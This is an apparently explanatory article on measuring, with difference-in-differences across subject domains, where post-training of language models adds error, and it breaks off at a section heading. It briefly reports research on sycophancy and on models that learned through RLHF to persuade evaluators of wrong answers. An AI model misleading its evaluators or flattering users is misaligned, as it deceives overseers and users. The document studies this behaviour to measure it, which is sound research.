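# Comparing base and post-trained models by domain to locate where fine-tuning adds error

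## Why compare a model before and after post-training

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to answer questions and follow instructions. In part of post-training, people, or other models standing in for them, usually compare answers and pick the better one, and training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. This should make the model more accurate where raters can tell right answers from wrong ones, but it may make some errors more common where they can't. Comparing the base and post-trained models subject by subject is a way to look for such errors.

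Three properties of a model matter here. Accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly according to the evaluator's answer key. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the questions it answers with 80% confidence. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy, for example by confirming a mistaken calculation.

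### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training, gives two replies to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then added text about the governor of Florida, some dated news items and a remark about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from that same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both replies contain the right answer, but a careless scorer could mistake the change in form for an improvement in knowledge.

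Recent base models have been trained on more than raw text, so they may already have seen the format of an assistant before post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose developers released the data and checkpoints from every stage. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), then on another 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. They deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the selected material to prepare the models for post-training.

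Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to a set of prompts. According to the RLHF Book, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. For Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons in writing before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million examples, with answers largely from other language models. They ran tests on the code and removed instruction-following answers that broke the prompt's constraints. After SFT, the model answers in the right form but may have picked up errors from its examples.

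Preference training typically starts from the SFT model. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score preferred answers higher, and they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which aims at the same optimum but trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

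What raters look for depends on their instructions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, and the researchers mostly let them decide what those words meant. The researchers did not focus on truthfulness and thought other techniques might work better for it. Some newer recipes have no raters in the ordinary sense. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took every preferred answer from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected answer from a version with 0.6 billion, because they expected the larger model to reason better. Nobody judged the individual pairs, so errors from that stage cannot come from misjudging individual answers.

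Many current training recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term introduced in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). The model answers problems with checkable results, and a program identifies the correct answers by comparing a number with the reference solution or running code against tests. Training then makes the correct answers more likely. RLVR itself uses no rater, but developers often combine it with other kinds of reward. About a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think were general chat, where another language model scored the replies.

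### How a rating error becomes a model error

Ratings affect the language model through the reward. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on how much higher its reward is, and rises with that difference. If raters prefer a wrong answer to the right one more often than not, a reward model that fits their choices well must give the wrong answer the higher reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) attributes the underlying problem to the reward model learning from human approval rather than from the truth, a difference that a language model can exploit.

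The training then maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The strength of the penalty is a number called beta. With the penalty in place, the best possible model has a simple form:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / beta) ÷ Z

The starting probability is the SFT model's, and Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. They also explain that the penalty keeps the optimum from being a model that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer.

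Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 70% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and the right answer's reward is higher by one beta. The right answer's probability then grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, relative to the wrong one. The weights become 0.70 × 2.72 = 1.90 against 0.30, and accuracy rises to 86%. If raters instead preferred the wrong answer, giving it the higher reward by the same amount, the weights are 0.70 against 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82. Accuracy drops to 46%, so the model is now wrong more often than right.

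The size of the gap depends on how lopsided the ratings are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap equals the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one answer over the other. The table shows this calculation for the same 70/30 model.

| Raters prefer the right answer in | Accuracy at beta = 1 | Accuracy at beta = 0.5 | Accuracy at beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of comparisons | 95% | 99% | over 99% |
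| 60% of comparisons | 78% | 84% | 99% |
| 40% of comparisons | 61% | 51% | 4% |

When the penalty is weak (a small beta), a slim majority of raters is enough to make the model almost entirely favor whichever answer they prefer. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of overshoot in practice, called preference collapse, in which preference-trained models typically favor the chosen answer by a wider margin than the raters did.

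The damage also depends on how likely the model was to answer correctly before post-training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that the shift is proportional to the starting probability of the bad behavior times the starting probability of its absence. A model that is right 99% of the time loses less than two points under the same reward gap that lowered the 70% model's accuracy by 24 points. The proof also covers questions with many possible answers. For these, the shift depends on how the average of exp(reward / beta) over the wrong answers compares with the average over the right ones, and a few wrong answers with very high scores can make the wrong answers' average higher. The paper's beta is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value there means more pressure toward high reward.

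The formula also applies to RLVR. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), only the source of the reward differs. A program that checks answers correctly never gives a wrong one the higher reward. If a tilt toward wrong answers does appear in RLVR, Shapira and colleagues attribute it to a badly specified checker, whereas in preference training they attribute it to the raters. The formula describes an ideal end point that real training only approximates, and Ettinger and colleagues dropped the drift penalty from their reinforcement learning stage. The 46% is an illustration of a mechanism, not a forecast of any actual model's score.

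### The hypothesis and two comparisons that cannot test it

Raters are probably better at judging some subjects than others. Casper and colleagues argue that people judge difficult tasks poorly even with full information and plenty of time, and they count this among the fundamental limits of RLHF. They cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that raters may mark down a correct answer they cannot follow or reward a wrong one that looks convincing. Training can make this problem worse. In the experiments of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an imperfect reward led models to persuade evaluators of wrong answers.

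Replacing crowdworkers with a language model may not help much. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines comparisons labeled by both crowdworkers and subject experts. Three model judges all agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. But on one dataset, the two experts assigned to an item disagreed half the time, so expert opinion is an unreliable standard too.

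The hypothesis is that errors from bad ratings gather in weakly rated domains, the subjects in which raters often prefer a wrong answer to a right one. If so, preference training should add more error there than in strongly rated domains, or remove less. The hypothesis could be true even if error falls in every subject. In the table above, raters who choose correctly 60% of the time still improve the model, but by less than raters who choose correctly 90% of the time.

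Testing only the finished model in weakly rated domains can't separate errors added by post-training from those left by pretraining. The final version of Olmo 3 Think with 32 billion parameters scored 96.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 30.9 on PopQA, which tests the recall of facts. The SFT model, which had not yet gone through preference training, scored 95.6 and 33.1. Nearly all of the final model's 65-point gap therefore existed before preference training, so the gap is weak evidence that raters who seldom know obscure facts made the model worse at recalling them.

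The other obvious test is to compare scores before and after post-training in one weakly rated domain. This accounts for the starting level, but it combines the effects of everything post-training does. On MATH, the 405-billion-parameter model of Lambert and colleagues scored 63.4 after SFT, 59.9 after DPO and 67.3 after RLVR. Comparing only the first and last scores would show a gain of about four points and miss the loss during DPO. The reverse happened on PopQA, where the large Olmo 3 Think model's score rose from 33.1 to 37.0 during DPO and then fell to 30.9 during reinforcement learning, so the overall decline is not evidence that DPO lowered the score.

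SFT can also change a model's judgment, before any preference training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. On average, post-training made them worse at telling whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but it corrected several models' answers about whether negated statements were true. In the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, the change in authorship judgments came during SFT. RLHF alone can also raise or lower accuracy. Bai and colleagues found that, without worked examples in the prompt, it lowered average accuracy on a group of standard tests in small models and raised it in large ones.

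Combining the two comparisons removes some of the bias in each. An evaluator can measure the change in error from base to post-trained model in the weakly rated domains and subtract the change in the strongly rated ones. This difference-in-differences cancels the starting levels and anything that post-training does equally to both groups. The remainder can be attributed to the raters only under the assumption of parallel trends, meaning that error would have changed equally in both groups had their raters been equally good. There is reason to doubt this assumption, because RLVR concentrates on subjects such as mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check and raters would also be expected to do well.

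## Calculating the difference-in-differences

The calculation needs four error rates: those of the base model and the post-trained model, each averaged over the weakly rated domains and over the strongly rated ones. The estimate, D, is

D = (post-trained error − base error, weakly rated) − (post-trained error − base error, strongly rated)

A positive D means that post-training added more error, or removed less, in the weakly rated domains than in the strongly rated ones. Suppose error falls from 40% to 30% in the weakly rated domains and from 40% to 22% in the strongly rated ones. D is then −10 − (−18) = +8 percentage points, even though post-training reduced error in both groups.

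### What parallel trends means here

Economists use difference-in-differences to study policies that reach some places and not others. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes, which only some states expanded. The change in insurance coverage in the other states serves as an estimate of how much coverage would have changed in the expanding states anyway. This works only if coverage would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the expansion.

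With language models, the treatment is poor rating rather than post-training, because every domain goes through post-training. The change in the strongly rated domains is an estimate of how the weakly rated domains would have changed with equally good raters. In the example, the weakly rated domains' error would have fallen by 18 points to 22%. Their actual error is 8 points higher, which is the estimated error added by poor rating.

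The method also assumes that the treatment has no effect before it begins. But rating errors could reach a model early, through instructions in the base training data or SFT answers from other language models. Olmo 3 was trained on both. If such text contains errors that the other models learned from their own raters, the starting point already includes part of the effect, and D will usually be too small.

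Spillover between domains is another risk. A model uses the same weights for every subject, so a habit that raters reward in one subject, such as confident wording, may spread to subjects with good raters. If it adds error there too, the subtraction removes part of the effect the evaluator is trying to measure.

### Checking the assumption with earlier checkpoints

An evaluator can't observe how the weakly rated domains would have changed with better raters, but can check whether the two groups moved in parallel before preference training began. Doing so requires a checkpoint from the end of SFT, which the table adds to the example.

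| Checkpoint | Error, weakly rated | Error, strongly rated | D since the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 40% | |
| After SFT | 33% | 30% | +3 |
| After preference training | 30% | 22% | +5 |

Of the 8 points, 3 appeared during SFT and 5 during preference training. The model's own preference raters cannot have caused the first 3, because they had not yet judged anything. If that 3-point gap is more than noise, these domains fail the test, and the evaluator should measure from the SFT checkpoint instead, which gives +5. The evaluator should treat even that figure with caution, since whatever separated the domains during SFT may have continued afterwards.

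Some developers release enough checkpoints for several such tests. Olmo 3, for example, has checkpoints from each stage of pretraining and from SFT. Its developers strengthened mathematics and code during pretraining, so if these are the strongly rated domains, they may well improve more than the others before any rater is involved.

Passing the test does not prove the assumption. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang in which the average heights of boys and girls move in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Because boys have bar mitzvahs at 13, a difference-in-differences estimate could wrongly attribute the divergence to bar mitzvahs instead of puberty. RLVR could be a similar confounder here because it starts late and favors checkable subjects.

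The test can also miss a real divergence. Suppose the domains drift apart at a steady rate, raters have no effect, and the evaluator measures the SFT and preference stages equally precisely. If the test has a 50% chance of detecting the drift during SFT, the evaluator also has a 50% chance of mistaking the same drift for a rater effect later. Roth and colleagues point out that this is ten times the nominal 5% error rate of a conventional significance test. They also cite simulations, calibrated to papers in three leading economics journals, in which drifts of this size often biased the result by as much as the estimated effect.

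Proceeding only when the test finds no drift can make the bias worse, because it selects the cases in which noise hid the drift. Some researchers therefore start by assuming a large early divergence and drop that assumption only if the data clearly show that it was small. An evaluator with few domains will rarely be able to show this.

### Bounding the violation

One can ask how badly parallel trends would have to fail before the conclusion changed, instead of treating the assumption as pass or fail. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2022) offers two main ways to limit the possible violations. One assumes that the violation during treatment is at most some multiple, M-bar, of the largest earlier violation. In the example, the estimated effect of preference training is 5 points and the earlier violation was 3 points. With M-bar at 1, the effect lies between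 5 − 3 = 2 and 5 + 3 = 8 points. The range reaches zero when M-bar is 5/3, about 1.7. Roth and colleagues recommend reporting this breakdown value routinely.

The other way assumes that the rate of divergence changes only gradually from one period to the next. If it had stayed at 3 points per stage, the effect would be 5 − 3 = 2 points. Allowing the rate to change by up to M points gives a range of 2 − M to 2 + M, which includes zero once M reaches 2. This assumption suits slow trends measured at regular intervals, such as changes in the labor market. SFT and preference training are different procedures of different lengths, so there is little reason to expect the rate to change smoothly between them, and a bound based on a multiple of the earlier violation is easier to defend.

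These ranges are calculated as if the 3 and the 5 were exact, but both are estimates. HonestDiD, the software package that accompanies Rambachan and Roth's paper, widens the intervals to allow for that. The choice of M-bar still depends on what happened during training. A value of 1 looks generous if preference training was the only late stage, but not if the developers also ran a long RLVR stage on mathematics.

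When there are several earlier checkpoints, the largest violation may come from a stage that has little in common with preference training. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) generalizes the bound so that an analyst can instead use an average or another weighted combination of the earlier violations, such as one that weights SFT more heavily than training on long documents.

Pooling can undermine both bounds. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) reports a pooled effect of +6.7 that appeared robust under the bound based on earlier violations, although a check of the separate cohorts put the effect near zero. The smoothness bound was too wide to be informative. A similar precaution for language models is to plot the earlier changes of every domain, since two domains that drift in opposite directions can produce a flat group average.

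### How the choice of scale can reverse the answer

So far D has been in percentage points, but which domain improved more can depend on the scale. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% in a strongly rated domain and from 85% to 95% in a weakly rated one, the strongly rated domain gains more in percentage points (20 versus 10) but less in log-odds (0.98 versus 1.21).

| Scale | Strongly rated, 60% to 80% | Weakly rated, 85% to 95% | Larger improvement |
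|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of accuracy | +20 | +10 | Strongly rated |
| Ratio of new to old accuracy | 1.33 | 1.12 | Strongly rated |
| Ratio of new to old error | 0.50 | 0.33 | Weakly rated |
| Log-odds of a right answer | +0.98 | +1.21 | Weakly rated |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The weakly rated domain gained 10 percentage points less, so D is +10 and seems to support the hypothesis, but it gained 0.23 more in log-odds, which counts against the hypothesis.

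In percentage points, parallel trends would require the weakly rated domain to gain 20 points as well, taking it from 85% to 105%, which is impossible. *Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference-In-Differences Models* (Athey and Imbens, 2002) gives a similar example, in which one group's success rate falls from 80% to 20% and the other starts at 50%, so the same fall would take it below zero. A domain with accuracy near 100% cannot gain many points, however good its raters are. This ceiling effect can produce a positive D without any rating error if the weakly rated domains have the higher base accuracy, and it can hide real rating error if they have the lower base accuracy.

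Econometrics has no general remedy for this dependence on scale. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that parallel trends holds on every order-preserving scale essentially only if the population splits into two parts, one where treatment is as good as random and one where the distribution of outcomes would have stayed the same over time without treatment. Neither description fits here, because nobody assigns good raters to subjects at random and post-training changes accuracy nearly everywhere.

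Roth and Sant'Anna's theorem has an exception for binary outcomes that is easy to misapply. If each answer is simply right or wrong, parallel trends in the average carries over to every rescaling, because rescaling can only replace 0 and 1 with two other numbers. The exception doesn't cover log-odds, which rescale the accuracy of a whole domain. Earlier checkpoints can't establish that parallel trends holds on a given scale either, since Roth and Sant'Anna note that trends can be parallel on several scales before treatment even though at least one of them fails afterwards.

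The choice of scale has to be argued from knowledge of the training process, and preference training gives a reason to use log-odds. At its ideal end point, preference training multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by exp(reward gap / beta). For a question with two possible answers, equally good raters therefore add the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting accuracy. By this reasoning, if one domain rose from 60% to 80%, a domain that started at 85% should have reached 93.8%. It actually reached 95%, which is slightly better, so this example gives no sign of harm from the raters.

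The argument applies to single questions and may not hold for a domain average. Suppose the 85% comes from a domain in which the model always answers 70% of the questions correctly and has an even chance on the other 30%. The same shift raises accuracy on the uncertain questions from 50% to 73%, and accuracy on the whole domain from 85% to 91.8%, a gain of 0.68 in log-odds instead of 0.98. An evaluator can reduce this problem by estimating the probability of a right answer for each question, from repeated samples or from the model's own probabilities, and using those estimates instead of the domain average.

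Athey and Imbens propose a method called changes-in-changes that doesn't require choosing a scale. If the base model answers a weakly rated question correctly with probability 0.85, the evaluator finds where 0.85 ranks among the strongly rated questions before post-training, say at the 70th percentile. The 70th percentile of the strongly rated questions after post-training, say 0.93, is the predicted probability for that question if its raters had been equally good. The estimated effect is the average gap between these predictions and the actual results.

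This method assumes that questions with the same starting probability would respond alike in both groups. It also needs graded outcomes, because with right-or-wrong scores its basic version would imply that accuracy in the strongly rated domains never changed. It cannot make predictions for questions whose starting probability is outside the range found in those domains.

If accuracy rises in one group and falls in the other, D has the same sign on every order-preserving scale of group accuracy. For example, between SFT and the end of training, Olmo 3 Think lost 2.2 points on fact recall and gained 0.6 on competition mathematics. With fact recall as the weakly rated domain, D is +2.8 points, or +0.25 in log-odds of error, though neither figure identifies the cause.

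The sign of D is also the same in points and log-odds when both groups start at the same accuracy. However, Roth and colleagues warn that matching on earlier outcomes, such as by selecting domains with similar base scores, can create bias. Some domains will match only because their base scores were high or low by chance, and their scores will move back toward their usual level at the next measurement. Selecting the domains on one half of the questions and computing D on the other half removes the part of this bias that comes from the choice of questions. When none of these conditions holds, the evaluator should report D in both points and log-odds. If the two differ in sign, the data do not settle the direction.

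### The regression

A regression gives the same estimate and makes it easier to add other variables. The data have two rows per question, one for each model:

error = question constant + a × post + D × (post × weak) + noise

Error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Post is 1 for the post-trained model, and weak is 1 for questions from weakly rated domains. The question constant accounts for how hard each question is. The coefficient a is the change in error in the strongly rated domains, and D is the coefficient on the interaction term, the product of post and weak. If domains differ in size, the evaluator should weight the questions so that each domain counts equally and the largest ones don't dominate.

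A logistic regression models the log-odds of an error, so D is in log-odds. Conditional logistic regression, the usual way to handle question constants in that model, uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Dividing domains into two groups discards information if some raters are much worse than others. The alternative replaces weak with a number for each domain, the share of comparisons in which its raters preferred a wrong answer to a right one:

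error = question constant + a × post + b × (post × rater error) + noise

If b is 0.3, a domain whose raters err 40% of the time has 9 points more added error than one whose raters err 10% of the time. The evaluator needs a measure of rater error that does not come from the models under test, and noise in that measure will usually bias b toward zero.

The relationship with rater accuracy may also not be a straight line. Under the formula for preference training, the log-odds of a right answer rise by the log-odds of a rater choosing correctly, divided by beta. A drop in rater accuracy from 90% to 60% lowers the rater's log-odds from 2.20 to 0.41, while an equal drop from 60% to 30% lowers them from 0.41 to −0.85. An evaluator who measures the outcome in log-odds should therefore try the log-odds of rater accuracy as the predictor.

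The regression can also control for other differences between domains, such as the amount of SFT data on each subject, by interacting them with post. Parallel trends then has to hold only among domains that are alike in those respects. Roth and colleagues caution against controlling for anything the treatment may have changed. The length of the post-trained model's answers is one such variable, since raters may have rewarded length, and controlling for it could remove part of the effect. With ten domains, the regression can include one or two controls at most.

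### How uncertain the estimate is

Both models should answer the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the difference between two models' scores on each question and taking the standard error of those differences. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so subtracting the scores cancels much of the variation.

Suppose accuracy on 500 questions from the strongly rated domain rises from 60% to 80%, with 25% of the answers changing from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong. The variance of the differences is 0.30 − 0.20² = 0.26, and the standard error is the square root of 0.26/500, or 2.3 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give 2.8 points. If 12% of the answers in the weakly rated domain change from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong, the variance is 0.13 and the standard error is 1.6 points.

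The standard error of D combines both uncertainties as the square root of 2.3² + 1.6², which is 2.8 points. For these two domains, D is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 4.5 to 15.5. In log-odds of error, the same answers give a D of −0.23 with a standard error of 0.24, which is compatible with no difference. The sign of D reverses between the two scales, but only the result in points is clearly different from zero.

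Questions that share a source give less information than the same number of independent questions. Miller found that accounting for shared passages roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. Sampling several answers to each question reduces the variance somewhat. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut it by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers, because this changes the behavior under study and may increase the variation between questions.

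A larger problem is that the hypothesis is about domains, so ten domains provide only ten observations, however many questions each contains. Features of a domain, such as how much training text covers it or how its answer key treats borderline cases, affect all its questions together. Adding questions makes the estimate for that domain more precise but doesn't average out these shared effects.

The next table shows a hypothetical case in which half the domains resemble the first domain above and half resemble the second. Within each half, the true change varies between domains with a standard deviation of 6 points.

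| Domains | Questions per domain | Standard error of D, counting questions only | Standard error of D, counting domains | 95% margin, counting domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 1.2 points | 4.0 points | ±9.2 points |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.4 points | 3.8 points | ±8.8 points |
| 40 | 500 | 0.6 points | 2.0 points | ±4.0 points |

Asking ten times as many questions barely changes the real uncertainty. Halving it takes four times as many domains. With ten domains of 500 questions each, an estimate of +8 points would not be distinguishable from zero, even though a margin calculated only from the number of questions would be ±2.4.

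The margins use a method by Donald and Lang that Roth and colleagues describe. It takes its critical value from a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of domains minus two, so for ten domains the margin is 2.31 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. The evaluator can compute one change per domain and use an ordinary t-test to compare the changes in the five weakly rated domains with those in the five strongly rated ones. The method assumes that domain-specific effects follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, which is hard to check with only five domains in each.

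A permutation test does not assume a normal distribution. The evaluator recomputes D for all 252 ways of labeling five of the ten domains as weakly rated and counts how often it is at least as far from zero as the observed D. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, so ten domains are enough to detect a very consistent pattern. The test still assumes that the labels would be interchangeable if raters had no effect.

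Sample-size planning should start with the number of domains and then move to the number of questions. Miller calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, an evaluator needs about 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models. D is a difference between two such differences, so detecting a 3-point D under the same assumptions takes about twice as many questions in each group, or nearly 3,900 in all. This total does not allow for variation between domains.

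Only a test of D can show whether post-training raised error more in one group of domains than in the other. A common shortcut is to test each group separately and compare the results, which can mislead. Suppose error rises by 4 points in the weakly rated domains and by 2 points in the strongly rated ones, each with a standard error of 1.8. The first rise is statistically significant (p = 0.03) and the second is not (p = 0.27), but the difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of 2.5. If the true rises were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 43% of the time, so these results don't justify concluding that post-training harmed only the weakly rated domains.

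### A published example from forecasting

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) tests such a difference directly, with model size in place of rater quality. It compares the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. All four models forecast the same 200 series: 100 simulated epidemics, in which cases grow exponentially until an intervention reverses them, and 100 series with straight-line growth. The study measures error with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole range of a model's forecasts with the actual outcome.

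The difference-in-differences for each series is (post-trained error − base error) at 405 billion parameters minus (post-trained error − base error) at 70 billion. On the epidemic series, 210 steps ahead, post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one, and the difference-in-differences was positive (p < 0.0001). On the straight-line series, post-training raised the smaller model's typical error by 20% and left the larger model's unchanged, so the difference-in-differences was negative (p = 0.03).

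A few forecasts missed so badly that the larger post-trained model's mean error on the epidemics was around 10^54, and its errors dominated the calculation in raw units. Merrill and colleagues therefore used a rank-based test and repeated it on the logarithm of the error, with the same conclusion. The choice of score can matter as much as the scale on which error is measured. In a separate comparison of 28 models on forecasts from a strategy game, more capable models did worse on a continuous score but better on a score based only on whether the outcome passes a threshold, even though the forecasts were identical.

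The researchers do not attribute the harm to preference training (RLHF), because their comparison also includes the effects of instruction tuning, safety filtering and format changes. Meta released no checkpoints from between the stages, so they could not separate these effects or check whether the models diverged earlier. They also had the models continue a row of numbers, because base models don't reliably follow formatting instructions, and they caution that the same pattern might not appear when models state their forecasts in a structured form.

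The low p-values show only that the result would probably hold for new series from the same simulator. They cannot show that post-training generally does more harm in larger models, because the comparison has just one base and post-trained pair at each size. Similarly, thousands of questions from two domains cannot show that poor rating generally adds error.

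## Choosing the models and ranking the domains

Before calculating D, an evaluator has to choose the "before" and "after" models and decide which domains count as weakly rated. Either choice can change D by several percentage points, so the evaluator should make both choices before seeing any results.

### Final models or stage checkpoints

The easiest pair to find is a base model and the finished assistant the same developer made from it. Many developers release both, so an evaluator can repeat the comparison across several model families. One exception is Qwen 3 32B, which has no released base model, according to Ettinger and colleagues.

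The larger problem is that such a pair can't show which stage of post-training added an error. This also limited the forecasting study in the previous section. Some developers release stage checkpoints, copies of the model saved at the end of each training stage, which let researchers measure each stage separately. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether chatbots reply in a user's own variety of English. They used ten open lineages with a checkpoint for every stage of post-training: four sizes of OLMo 2, two of Olmo 3, two of Tülu 2, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, and Zephyr 7B. They also isolated the preference stage of SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face.

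One of their measures was how much replies adopted a user's British spelling, on a scale where 1 means the replies differed as much as the users' requests did. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.17 as a base model, 0.12 after SFT, 0.06 after DPO, and 0.06 after RLVR. Comparing only the first and last models would show the same overall decline, but not that more than half of it came during DPO.

Checkpoints from successive training stages don't always follow the obvious order. Ettinger and colleagues started the SFT of Olmo 3 Instruct, the variant that answers without written reasoning, from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think. The change from the base model to the Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore includes two rounds of SFT. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter version, the extra round raised the score on MATH by 5.6 points but the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, by only 0.1.

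Developers also choose which checkpoints to release. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO and selected checkpoints partly by their benchmark scores. Scores on chat and logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on competition mathematics had not yet leveled off. Where developers stop therefore affects D, even with the same raters. An evaluator can't undo this choice but can at least test the models on questions that weren't used to make it.

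The exact version of each model is also worth recording. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think both have 32 billion parameters but differ in the length of their reinforcement learning. The one trained longer scored 68.1 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, and the other scored 47.6. Intermediate checkpoints usually have their own model cards, such as the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*.

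### Instruction data in the base model

Adding instructions and worked answers late in pretraining, as Olmo 3's developers did, can raise a base model's scores before post-training begins.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, measured the effect directly on a model with 1.9 billion parameters. They continued training from the same late-pretraining checkpoint in two separate runs with the same number of steps. One run used only ordinary text, and the other replaced 7% of it with instruction data. The table shows the scores.

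| Test | Ordinary text only | With 7% instruction data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.75 | 59.57 | +16.82 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.81 | 28.89 | +16.08 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 43.75 | 51.21 | +7.46 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.20 | 18.29 | +6.09 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 63.21 | 57.80 | −5.41 |

Suppose an evaluator treats GSM8K as strongly rated and MMLU as weakly rated, and that post-training would bring both versions to the same final scores. Starting from the version with instruction data makes D smaller by 16.08 − 7.46, or 8.6 points. This change is as large as the effect in the previous section's worked example, but raters play no part in it. Whether D shrinks or grows depends on which group the instruction data helped more. That direction may not be stable for a given test, because in the two full models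 that Li and colleagues released, the one with instruction data scored 18 points higher on HellaSwag.

In Olmo 3, about 6% of the 100 billion tokens in the selected material were instructions, and another 8% were written-out reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues tested an earlier version of this mix with and without both kinds of data. Including both raised the average score from 43.1 to 48.7 in mathematics, but only from 66.7 to 68.1 in general question answering.

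Most developers do not publish their pretraining data, so an evaluator often can't look up how much instruction data a base model has seen. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found indirect evidence that pretraining on such data is common. They compared 56 base models and estimated how much better those trained after November 2023 did than older ones with the same amount of pretraining computation. The newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After every model was fine-tuned on the same data (about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K), both leads shrank to half a point, and neither remaining difference was statistically significant.

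Much of the lead seems to come from familiarity with the test format. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear lead when the researchers scored each possible answer by how likely the model was to write it. The newer models did lead on the same questions when the prompt listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. Memorized test questions would not explain this pattern well.

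Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend fine-tuning all models on the same task data before comparing them. In a study of rater error, this adjusted comparison is better used alongside the unadjusted one than in place of it. The fine-tuning data contain correct answers, so they could also remove some of the errors that preference training added. If D is large before the adjustment and close to zero after it, the evaluator can't tell whether the original difference came from format or from rater error that the extra training removed.

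Measuring from the SFT checkpoint avoids much of the problem, because by then the model has learned to answer questions, whatever its pretraining contained. An evaluator who needs a true base model can use an Olmo 3 checkpoint from before it was trained on the selected material. Li and colleagues also released Index-1.9B-Pure, a version of their model trained without instruction data, but they built their chat model from the other version. Subtracting Pure's scores from the chat model's would therefore count the effect of the instruction data as an effect of post-training.

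Leaked test questions can raise the starting scores too. Ettinger and colleagues searched their training material for benchmark questions and removed the complete test or validation sets they found, many of which were in existing instruction collections. Scores on some reading and mathematics tests were noticeably lower after the removal, while others barely changed. If a developer has not searched for leaked questions, the base model may look better than it is in the domains those questions cover.

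### Measuring how well raters judge each domain

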